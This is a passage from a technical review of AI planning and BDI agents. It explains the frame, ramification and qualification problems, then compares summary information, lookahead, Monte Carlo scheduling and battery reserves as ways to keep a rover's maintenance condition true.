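The accepted solutions replace these statements with the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express this default because it never lets a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, which allow such cancellations. Early versions gave wrong answers even in simple scenarios, but according to the Encyclopedia, this narrow problem is more or less solved.

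The default did not protect R1, because the list of effects was incomplete. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith call the difficulty of listing every change the ramification problem. Their approach derives indirect effects from general rules about the world. In one example, a room becomes stuffy if both of its ventilation ducts are blocked, and a plant already stands on one of them. If a robot moves a chest onto the other, the rule implies that the room becomes stuffy, although the description of "move" does not mention air. Similarly, if R1 had a rule that things on a wagon move with it, its model would have placed the bomb outside. The designer does not have to list each consequence separately, but someone still has to supply the rules.

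### Conditions that nobody listed

Listing all of an action's preconditions is as hard as listing all its effects. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy calls the difficulty with preconditions the qualification problem. For a person to cross a river in a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. However many conditions a designer lists, somebody can think of another. Ginsberg and Smith also credit McCarthy with the example of a car that will not start because there is a potato in its tailpipe.

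Ginsberg and Smith divide the problem into three difficulties. The model's language may be unable to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and checking them all before every action may take too long. Their method addresses only the last two. In a world with n blocks, a list of everything that could prevent a move needs up to n − 1 entries for each block, or a total of up to 9,900 for 100 blocks. They replace the list with one general rule, that two objects cannot be in the same place. The program works out the result of a move as if nothing could prevent it, and rejects the move if the result breaks the rule. The designer must still specify which rules can block which actions, because the rules alone do not determine whether the potato stops the engine or the engine blows out the potato.

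McCarthy suggests that a program should assume a boat is usable unless the known facts imply that something prevents its use. This assumption is correct only if the program has considered all the relevant facts. McCarthy discusses a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. By convention, the puzzle contains only what its text mentions or implies, so someone who proposes a bridge half a mile upstream, or objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat, has misunderstood it. A person at a real river could only hypothesize that there is no bridge. A verification tool applies the puzzle's convention to its model, and the engineer has to decide whether that convention is safe for the real rover.

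A missing precondition can make the claim that every plan keeps C true false, because failed actions often have effects. A rover whose wheels spin against a rock uses charge without moving, and with B = 7, wasting one unit this way on the direct trip is enough to bring it home with an empty battery. If a blocked action had no effect, the missing precondition would not harm the claim, because the model would only include some journeys that can't happen.

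### Deciding what is relevant

A robot with good rules and many facts still needs to find the relevant ones in time. When it takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to update its record of where the cup is. It could leave all its other records alone, a strategy that McDermott named after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. This is fast, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now wrong.

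Which facts matter also depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there is no predetermined limit to what might be relevant. Hubert Dreyfus thought any attempt to write rules for each context would lead to a regress, because the robot would first have to recognise the context, which means picking out relevant features using a wider context.

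Some replies, including those of Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, propose giving an agent a stock of stereotyped situations, each with its usual features and events. The agent assumes that everything is as usual and watches only for certain departures. Dennett grants that such systems often behave sensibly, but objects that they cannot recover when events depart from the stereotypes in ways the designer did not foresee. The designer then has to add the new case by hand.

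Another reply is to use heuristics, rules of thumb that save time but are sometimes wrong. McDermott points out that people also overlook consequences of their actions, so a robot need not be perfect either. Fodor answers that this does not explain how a heuristic separates what to consider from what to ignore. Dennett adds that, besides planning well, people avoid many mistakes by remembering earlier ones and checking their progress often.

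Dreyfus took the more radical view that the problem comes partly from assuming that internal representations of the world guide intelligent behaviour. Wheeler (2008) discusses this view in *Cognition in Context*, and elsewhere favours robots that respond directly to their surroundings over robots that reason from stored descriptions. Dreyfus thought that early robots of this kind avoided the problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their environment. Shanahan and Baars proposed instead that many specialised processes work in parallel, each judging what is relevant to it, and contribute their results to a shared workspace.

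For verification, the appeal to local models is the most useful of these replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the philosophical objections do not affect researchers who only want to build better programs, not human-level intelligence. Engineers can study a rover's track, decide which facts matter and correct the model when they find an error. This is much harder for a household robot that encounters new objects every day. Heuristics may make such a robot useful, but a claim about every plan requires more than an agent that is usually right. A robot without an explicit model may also perform well, but verifying it would require someone else to model the robot and its surroundings.

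### Agents that revise plans before a failure

BDI agents usually handle outside changes while they run, often only after an action has failed. *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans* (White, Tate and Rovatsos) tests agents that try to predict failures and revise their plans beforehand.

For each action, these agents have a list of preconditions, a list of effects and an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the action is to succeed in given circumstances. Driving on a slippery road, for example, gets a lower estimate than driving on a dry one. This partly addresses the qualification problem, because a condition that makes failure more likely can lower the estimate without being a precondition. As the agent carries out a plan, it repeats these steps:

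1. Predict the state before each remaining action by applying the effects of the actions before it.
2. Find actions whose preconditions will not hold or whose estimate is below a threshold.
3. Try to restore the missing preconditions, for example by having a bulldozer clear a road, or replace the action.
4. If this fails, replan larger and larger parts of the plan.

The experiments simulated a delivery service in which floods, landslips and newly dangerous places interfered with the trucks' routes. After a failed action, the cargo might be destroyed or spilled, or the vehicle damaged. White and colleagues varied the probability of each kind of harm from 20% to 80%. They compared the proactive agents with agents that replanned only after a failure and agents that gave up after one. For each approach they averaged ten runs of 100 deliveries:

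| | 20% chance of harm | 80% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed, proactive | about 95% | about 95% |
| Deliveries completed, replanning after failure | 61.9% | 26.6% |
| Deliveries completed, no recovery | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Planner calls per completed delivery, proactive | 9.91 | 11.03 |
| Planner calls per completed delivery, replanning after failure | 5.62 | 19.51 |

When failures seldom did harm, predicting them therefore took more planning than waiting for them. When failures usually did harm, predicting them took less planning, and the agents that waited often had to plan with damaged vehicles and still failed to make many of their deliveries.

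A larger version of the experiment, which White (2017), in *CAMP-BDI*, describes, comprised 6,240 runs on two maps. It included a setting in which failures did no lasting harm, and agents that replanned after every action, whether or not it had failed. These are the shares of deliveries completed on the larger map with the most frequent outside changes:

| Chance of each kind of harm after a failure | Proactive | Replanning after every action | Replanning after failure |
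|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.5% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| 25% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 45.2% |
| 50% | 66.9% | 38.4% | 27.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 15.3% |

When failures did no harm, the proactive agents did much worse. The other agents could keep trying a risky action until it worked, but the proactive agents could not recover from a failed action and lost the delivery. More than 99% of their actions succeeded even on this map, but a delivery took dozens of actions, any one of which could end it by failing. White and colleagues do not expect any agent to foresee every failure, and recommend combining prediction with recovery after failures.

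The simulation favoured prediction in two ways. White based the estimates of success on knowledge of the simulated world and assumed they were accurate. The simulation also excluded failures caused purely by an event during an action, because the proactive agents could not have predicted them. The results are good evidence that prediction helps when failures do lasting harm and the agent's model includes their causes. They do not measure how the agents would perform if the model left out a hazard such as sand on the road.

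### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

An engineer can keep a claim about every plan by stating what it assumes about the environment. As before, σ is a sequence of actions, e is one way the environment could behave, and run(σ, e) is the resulting course of events. If A(e) means that e satisfies the assumptions, the claim becomes:

**∀σ ∀e [ A(e) ∧ achieves(run(σ, e), G) → keeps(run(σ, e), C) ]**

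For the rover, A might be that each move uses one or two units, nothing else uses charge, and the gauge is accurate. Even then, not every plan is safe, because the rover can waste moves. But suppose the engineer adds a rule to its controls: it may move away from the depot only if, after using two units, it would still have more than twice as many units as its new distance from the depot. "The charge is more than twice the distance" is then an inductive invariant:

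- At the start, the distance is 0 and the charge is B.
- A move away preserves the statement because the rule forbids any move that might not.
- A move towards the depot lowers the charge by at most 2 and twice the distance by exactly 2.
- A recharge happens at distance 0 and leaves B units.

The battery is therefore never flat, but the rover needs a larger one, B = 13, to be certain of reaching cell 3.

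The proof does not require a list of everything that might make a move use extra units. It covers sand, a worn wheel, a headwind and causes that nobody has thought of, as long as they add no more than one unit per move. Assuming a limit on the size of the disturbances avoids much of the qualification problem, but the engineer still needs grounds for believing the limit. If the assumptions are false on every real journey, the claim remains true but covers none of them, just as "every plan keeps C true" is true of a rover with no plans.

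The condition is at least as likely to hold as the assumptions are. Suppose each move has a 1% chance of using two units, independently of the others. With B = 7, the direct trip is safe only if no move uses two units, so it fails about once in 17 trips. With B = 9, the rover can tolerate two such moves and fails about once in 51,000 trips. These figures depend on independence, which sand makes unlikely because the rover crosses the same ground on the way out and back. McCarthy also doubts that probabilities solve the qualification problem, because people usually assign no probability to possibilities they haven't considered.

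The rover can test some assumptions as it drives by measuring how much charge each move uses. If a move uses three units, the assumption about charge use has failed. The proof applies again from the current state if the remaining charge is still more than twice the distance and later moves stay within the limit. Otherwise, the rover may still get home, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The measurement can also come too late, as when a short circuit empties the battery in cell 3 before the rover can react.

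## Summaries, limited lookahead and sampling while the agent runs

An agent that must choose its next action within seconds often has no time for a complete search, especially if its goals keep changing. Researchers have developed methods that need less computation to predict whether an action will break a maintenance condition. The agent can calculate bounds on the resources its plans could use, look only a few steps ahead, or simulate a random sample of futures. If it can't predict reliably, it can keep a large reserve of resources instead.

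### Adding up what plans may use

In the early 2000s, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff developed "summary information" for BDI agents. A summary records, for each goal and plan in a goal-plan tree, what every way of carrying it out must do and what some way might do. For a resource such as battery charge, this takes two numbers, the least and the most that the agent can use. A program calculates them from the bottom of the tree upwards:

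- A plan needs all its steps, so the program adds up their minimums, and separately their maximums.
- A goal needs only one of its alternative plans, so the program takes the smallest minimum and the largest maximum.

Suppose a plan has two subgoals. The alternatives for the first cost 6 or 10 units, and those for the second cost 3 or 5:

```
PLAN: 9 to 15 units
|
+-- SUBGOAL 1: 6 to 10
|     +-- PLAN: 6
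|     +-- PLAN: 10
+-- SUBGOAL 2: 3 to 5
      +-- PLAN: 3
      +-- PLAN: 5
```

Whatever it chooses, an agent keeps at least one unit if it starts with 16 or more, and runs out if it starts with 9 or fewer. Between those amounts, the result depends on its choices. With 12 units, the agent should reject the 10-unit alternative because the whole plan would then use at least 13. With the 6-unit alternative, the plan uses at most 11, so either choice for the second subgoal is safe.

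With twenty such choices in a row, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to carry out the plan, but the program examines only 40 alternatives. One more choice would double the number of ways but add only two alternatives to examine. The method also works for several goals at once. If nothing restores the resource, the order of the steps doesn't affect the total, so the program can add up the goals' maximums.

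In *Continuous Refinement of Agent Resource Estimates*, Morley, Myers and Yorke-Smith (2006) extended the method to plans with parallel steps, conditions and loops. They distinguish resources that a task uses up, such as money, from those it gives back, such as a software licence. Two tasks that each need a licence can share one if they run one after the other, but need two if they run in parallel. For a loop, the program needs a maximum number of rounds, which it can calculate by dividing the longest time the loop can last by the shortest time one round takes. They proved that actual resource use stays within the calculated limits, provided that no task fails and each basic task stays within its own limits.

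Their example is an office assistant program that organises a group visit. Before it starts, it calculates a total cost of between 420 and 1,400. Security clearance costs 100 plus 50 per visitor, and the program knows there are four visitors, so this will cost exactly 300. All the uncertainty comes from the catering, which could cost from 20 to 1,000 because the program doesn't yet know how many people will attend. If it later learns that 30 people will attend and chooses an outside caterer who charges between 10 and 20 per person, the catering will cost between 300 and 600, and the total will be between 700 and 1,000.

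As long as every task succeeds, the limits only become narrower. If a task fails, the agent may return to alternatives it had ruled out, and the limits can widen again. Morley and colleagues leave failures out of the calculation and expect the agent to hold a reserve for minor failures.

A summary can also cover failures if the agent tries each alternative at most once and a failed plan uses no more than a successful one. In the worst case, the agent then tries every alternative for a goal, so the program adds their maximums instead of taking the largest. For the plan with two subgoals, this gives 6 + 10 + 3 + 5 = 24 units instead of 15. The uniform tree with 62 actions, which has about 2.5 × 10¹³ paths with failure handling, is just as easy to summarise. The agent carries out each action at most once, so if every action uses one unit, a battery of 63 units does not run flat on any path.

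Shaw and Bordini, in *Towards Alternative Approaches to Reasoning About Goals*, warn that summary information can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. Storing only a lower and an upper limit for each goal avoids this growth, but doesn't show which totals between the limits are possible. Listing every possible total could take up to 1,048,576 entries for twenty two-way choices.

### When the agent can recharge

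Minimum and maximum use are much less informative when the agent can restore the resource. Suppose the programmer deletes the plan "leave at once" from the rover's plan library, so that the rover always recharges after testing its wheels. With B = 7, every route through the tree is now safe. The direct trip ends with one unit left. The wheel test leaves five units, the recharge restores the battery to seven, and the trip again ends with one unit left. But the summary gives a maximum use of eight units, so the rover appears to need a battery of nine.

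Subtracting the charge that the rover regains doesn't solve the problem. A recharge can restore anything from nothing to a full battery, depending on the level beforehand, so the maximum net use is still eight. A plan can also violate the condition even when its net use is low. A plan that uses ten units and then restores ten has a net use of zero, but it would drain an eight-unit battery before the recharge. Morley and colleagues consider combined use and production important, but their method doesn't cover it.

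For a single battery, a more detailed summary gives an exact answer. For each goal and plan, the program stores a table of the lowest possible final charge for each starting charge, or "unsafe" if some route breaks the condition. It builds a plan's table by feeding the result of each step into the table for the next, and a goal's table by taking the worst result among the alternatives. In the changed library with B = 7, the wheel test takes the charge from 7 to 5, the recharge takes it back to 7, and the trip takes it to 1. In the original library, the worst alternative after the wheel test is to leave with 5 units, so the program marks the plan as unsafe.

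The tables are exact because extra charge never makes a later step worse, so the program can track only the lowest charge level. This assumes that the rover's choice of plans doesn't depend on its charge and that it finishes one goal before starting another. If the rover alternates between goals, a recharge in one plan may come at any point in another, and the program has to consider the possible orders.

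### Checking a goal before pursuing it

In *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) used summaries to let agents act before a condition fails. Before the rover pursues a goal, it compares the charge the goal may use with the charge it has. If the battery would fall too low partway through, the rover recharges first. An agent can also decline to adopt a goal that would put the condition at risk.

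The comparison has to cover everything up to the next opportunity to recharge. With B = 6, checking only the visit to cell 3 would reveal no problem, even though the rover would have no charge left when it got home.

*Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014) gives a later account of the approach. According to Harland and colleagues, who build on it, the agent can take plans for preventing or repairing a violation from its library, compute them when it needs them, or combine the two. In their version, the agent retries a failed repair and may give up the maintenance goal if it believes it can't restore the condition.

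Harland and colleagues also suggest using predictions to choose between goals, since a set of goals may break a condition that a smaller set would keep. Suppose a rover with 30 units has four goals, which may use up to 12, 9, 8 and 6 units. All four may use up to 35 units, but the first three use at most 29, so the rover can safely pursue those three.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, in *Satisfying Maintenance Goals*, object that an agent that checks a goal only in advance does not notice if something starts to go wrong later, and that a preventive plan doesn't guarantee that the agent can then pursue its goal safely. Wu and colleagues add that the method of Duff and colleagues assumes that preventive actions don't affect the agent's other goals. That is often false for a rover. If it is three moves from its next site and turns back to recharge, it may end up eight moves away, and its earlier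 calculations no longer apply.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk proposed that the agent instead check before every action. It looks n steps ahead, takes an action only if at least one continuation keeps the condition true throughout those steps, and stops if no action passes.

They define this for infinite runs, in which the last state repeats forever if the agent has nothing left to do. The first k states of a run are safe with n-step lookahead if:

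**C holds in each of the first k + n − 1 states of the run**

With n = 1, the agent checks only the state it is about to enter. This is enough to prevent it from ever breaking the condition, provided that its model is correct and nothing else changes the world. But with a short lookahead, the agent may reach a state where it can do nothing more without breaking the condition.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk proved that, under this definition, looking further ahead never allows an agent to do more. Any run that it can follow with a longer lookahead is the beginning, or the whole, of one that it can follow with a shorter lookahead. They also proved that an agent with infinite lookahead follows only runs in which the condition never fails, while an agent with finite lookahead may also follow runs that stop just before a violation.

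They also proved that one step of lookahead is as good as infinitely many if the agent can undo every action and has at least one safe action at the start. Such an agent never gets stuck, because it can always go back. It may still fail to achieve its goals, for instance by doing and undoing the same action forever. This result doesn't apply to the rover, because driving back to the previous cell doesn't restore the charge it used.

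Looking one step ahead can be enough even when the agent can't undo its actions. In their main example, a truck carries two parcels from a to b, with two stops on the way. It starts with two units of fuel and uses one on each of the three legs. A filling station at the first stop fills the tank to three units. When the truck reaches this stop, it has one unit left. Looking one step ahead shows that driving on would empty the tank, so the agent fills it up. The truck then arrives at b with one unit left.

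Looking one step ahead keeps the condition true but does not guarantee that the rover gets home. With B = 7, the rover can go to cell 1 and back, set out again without recharging, and reach the dead end in cell 3 with two units left. It then moves back to cell 2 and stays there forever, because any further move would empty the battery.

Looking three steps ahead would have prevented this, because the rover would have turned back from cell 2 and recharged. It had three units left in cell 2 on the way out. Moving to cell 3 would have left it with two, and the next two moves would have used those up, whichever way it went.

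With some other batteries, three steps aren't enough. A rover in cell 2 with four units can move to cell 3 and make two more moves before its battery runs flat on the fourth move, as it arrives at the depot. On this track, four steps are always enough:

- If a move leaves the rover with no more charge than its distance from the depot, it has at most three units left and can't recharge before they run out. The violation comes within three further moves, so the rover detects it.
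- If a move leaves it with more charge than that, it can drive home, recharge and carry on, so a safe continuation exists.

A four-step lookahead therefore allows exactly the moves that keep the charge greater than the distance to the depot. The rover has at most two actions in each cell, so it checks at most 2⁴ = 16 sequences before each decision.

The same reasoning gives a lookahead of 21 steps for a 20-by-20 grid where the farthest corner is 20 moves from the depot. With up to four moves in each cell, that could mean 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, sequences. Merging sequences that lead to the same state would greatly reduce the work, but it is simpler to replace "battery at least 1" with "charge greater than distance to the depot", which requires looking only one step ahead. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk leave it to the designer to work out the necessary range from knowledge of the domain.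 A designer who can do that may also be able to write a stricter condition that needs only one step.

None of these checks ensures progress towards the goals. A rover with four-step lookahead could keep recharging and driving between the depot and cell 1. It has to look at least six steps ahead, the length of the direct trip, to confirm that its first move leads to a safe plan.

### When no action is acceptable

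Sometimes no course of action satisfies both the achievement goals and the maintenance condition. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk discuss three policies for this case. An agent can refuse to act, which makes sense if the parcels contain the parts of one closet and are useless separately. It can break the condition as briefly as possible, which may be acceptable if slightly overloading the truck does little harm. Or it can reduce its achievement goal.

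They chose to reduce the goal, and describe a procedure for doing so:

1. For each available action, look for a continuation that keeps the condition true for n steps.
2. If any actions pass, choose one of them.
3. If none pass, pick the action with the fewest conflicts, weaken the achievement goal that led to it, and work out the available actions again.

In the example, the two parcels weigh 3 and 2 units, and the load must stay below 4. With two-step lookahead, the agent finds at the start that whichever parcel it loads first, loading the second would break the limit. It then removes one parcel from its goal and delivers the other. With one-step lookahead, it discovers the problem only after loading the first parcel. By then it can no longer choose which one to take, because it can unload only at b.

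The published pseudocode wrongly treats a state with no further actions as a conflict, so the truck would not unload its last parcel because it would have nothing left to do afterwards. Counting such states as safe corrects the error and matches the formal definition.

A more serious limitation is that the agent weakens its goals only if every available action fails the check. For example, the rover with B = 6 has no safe plan. With four-step lookahead, it never enters cell 3, because it would arrive with three units and come home empty. But it can always drive back to the depot and recharge, so some action always passes the check and it never weakens its goals. It could keep driving forever without achieving them. To detect that its goals conflict with the required condition, it would have to search for a complete plan and find that none exists.

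With one-step lookahead, the same rover visits cell 3 and then stops in cell 1 on the way home, with one unit left. It has achieved one of its goals, whereas the more cautious rover never visits cell 3. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk point out that an agent looking further ahead may achieve fewer goals, because it avoids paths that would later lead to a violation.

### Sampling possible futures

Wu and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible futures partly at random. Before each step, their scheduler builds a tree of the actions that the agent could take next. It repeats four operations:

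1. Follow the tree from the current state to a promising point.
2. Add a possible next action there.
3. Simulate the rest of the run with random choices.
4. Record the result at every point on the path back to the current state.

A simulation ends when the agent has achieved its goals with every condition true, when it can no longer achieve any of its remaining goals, or when it can't restore a condition. In the experiments, the scheduler performed these operations 100 times before each step and ran ten simulations each time, so the agent chose every step using 1,000 simulated runs.

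Wu and colleagues compared four agents in an experiment with a 40-unit battery on a 20-by-20 grid, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Two were the reactive and proactive agents of Duff and colleagues. The other two, also one reactive and one proactive, used this sampling scheduler. The reactive agent of Duff and colleagues used the most charge, followed by their proactive agent, which predicted its consumption from summaries. Both sampling agents used less, and the proactive one used the least.

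Even the sampling agent that recharged only reactively did better than the agent with summaries, and the advantage grew with the number of sites. Organising visits well therefore seems to have saved more charge than predicting violations did. Wu and colleagues explain that their scheduler can find actions that serve several goals at once, such as a move that brings the rover closer to two sites.

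The results don't include how often the battery ran flat, which would have been interesting because one corner of the grid is 20 moves from the depot, whichever of the four central cells the depot occupies. Even the shortest round trip to that corner uses all 40 units of battery. With 15 random sites, about one run in 27 includes the corner, and every such run would have violated the condition "battery at least 1".

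Even without such a corner, 100 runs would be weak evidence of safety. If none of them contained a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The 1,000 simulations before each step can also miss rare events. If exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty choices breaks the condition, 1,000 random runs have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

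An agent choosing its own actions needs to find a safe way to continue rather than every violation, but safe ways can also be rare. Suppose the rover is 20 moves from the depot with 21 units left, and at each step of a simulation it chooses at random between heading home and driving further away. It gets home safely in only about one simulation in a million. The search does better than chance because it returns to promising parts of the tree, but no fixed number of simulations guarantees that it will find the way home.

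Sampling can still provide a guarantee about a single plan. If a simulated run achieves all the goals and keeps the condition true throughout, and the classical assumptions hold, the agent can store that run and follow it. But the scheduler returns only the next action and then samples again, so the agent may abandon a safe plan it has found and fail to find another. An agent could avoid this by keeping the stored plan until a simulation produces a better one that is also safe.

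### Goals that include a condition

In 2024, the scheduling research moved on to goals that combine achieving something with keeping something true. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* gives the example of recharging at some point and never letting the battery become empty, written in temporal logic as ◇full ∧ □¬empty.

Goal-plan trees are poorly suited to such goals. They show what must be true before the agent starts a plan or action, but have no way to state a condition on the whole execution. They may also need exponentially many branches to show every order in which the agent could achieve the parts of a goal. The 2024 method instead represents each goal by a "reward machine", an automaton that follows what happens and gives the agent a reward or penalty. For the goal of reaching a particular cell without falling into a hole, the machine has three states:

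| State of the machine | What has happened | Reward on entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Neither event so far | none |
| Arrived | The rover has reached the cell | 1 |
| Fallen | The rover has fallen into a hole | −∞ |

The "fallen" state records a violation, much like the flag does. A verifier searches for any plan that sets the flag, whereas this agent looks for a course of action with a high total reward. If the agent breaks the condition, it drops the goal. The machine records the violation but doesn't physically prevent it.

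The designer can also use a finite penalty, which turns the condition into a preference. An agent that gains 10 for reaching its destination and loses 4 for breaking the condition will break the condition if there is no other way to get there. That may be reasonable if it means taking a road that is slightly too steep, but not if it means having a flat battery in cell 3.

The method also allows plans the agent has learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. A learned plan gives the next action for the current situation but doesn't list future steps, so a program can't calculate a summary by adding them up. The designer would need to supply a limit on what the plan may use, or the agent would have to simulate the plan.

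### Keeping a larger reserve

Harland and colleagues note that lookahead is generally not fully reliable and covers only a limited time. An agent that can't predict violations reliably can fall back on the stricter threshold that a reactive agent needs. Wu and colleagues suggest 20% charge, for instance, if that is enough to reach a charging point from anywhere the agent might be.

If the agent has to obey it, such a threshold can give a stronger guarantee than sampling. On the four-cell track, a rover that turns back when its charge falls to 4 moves away from the depot only if it has at least five units. "The charge is greater than the distance to the depot" is then an inductive invariant:

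- A move away leaves at least four units, and the distance is at most three.
- A move towards the depot lowers both numbers by one.
- A recharge happens at distance 0 and leaves a full battery.

The rover therefore never runs out of power, whatever its goals and however it chooses its plans. It needs only the correct energy use for each move and the greatest possible distance from the depot, not a forecast of its future actions.

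The guarantee disappears if the agent may ignore the threshold. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the reactive agent of Duff and colleagues had to return to the depot as soon as its charge fell to 20 units. The reactive sampling agent could choose at that threshold whether to recharge or continue with its other goals.

A rover that turns back at a fixed threshold leaves some of its charge unused. Suppose every site on the grid is within five moves of the depot. A rover that turns back at 20 units gets 20 moves from each charge before heading home. A rover that compares its charge with its distance from the depot can make at least 34, because from five moves away it needs only six units to get home with one left.

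The reserve also has to grow with the uncertainty. If any move may use two units instead of one, the rover on the four-cell track needs seven units in cell 3 to be sure of getting home. It has to turn back when its charge falls to eight, because moving outwards from cell 2 with eight units could leave it in cell 3 with only six. On the grid, the corresponding reserve for the farthest corner is 41 units, which is more than the battery holds, so a single threshold leaves the rover no charge for its work. The designer then has to provide a larger battery, add another charging point or restrict how far the rover may go.
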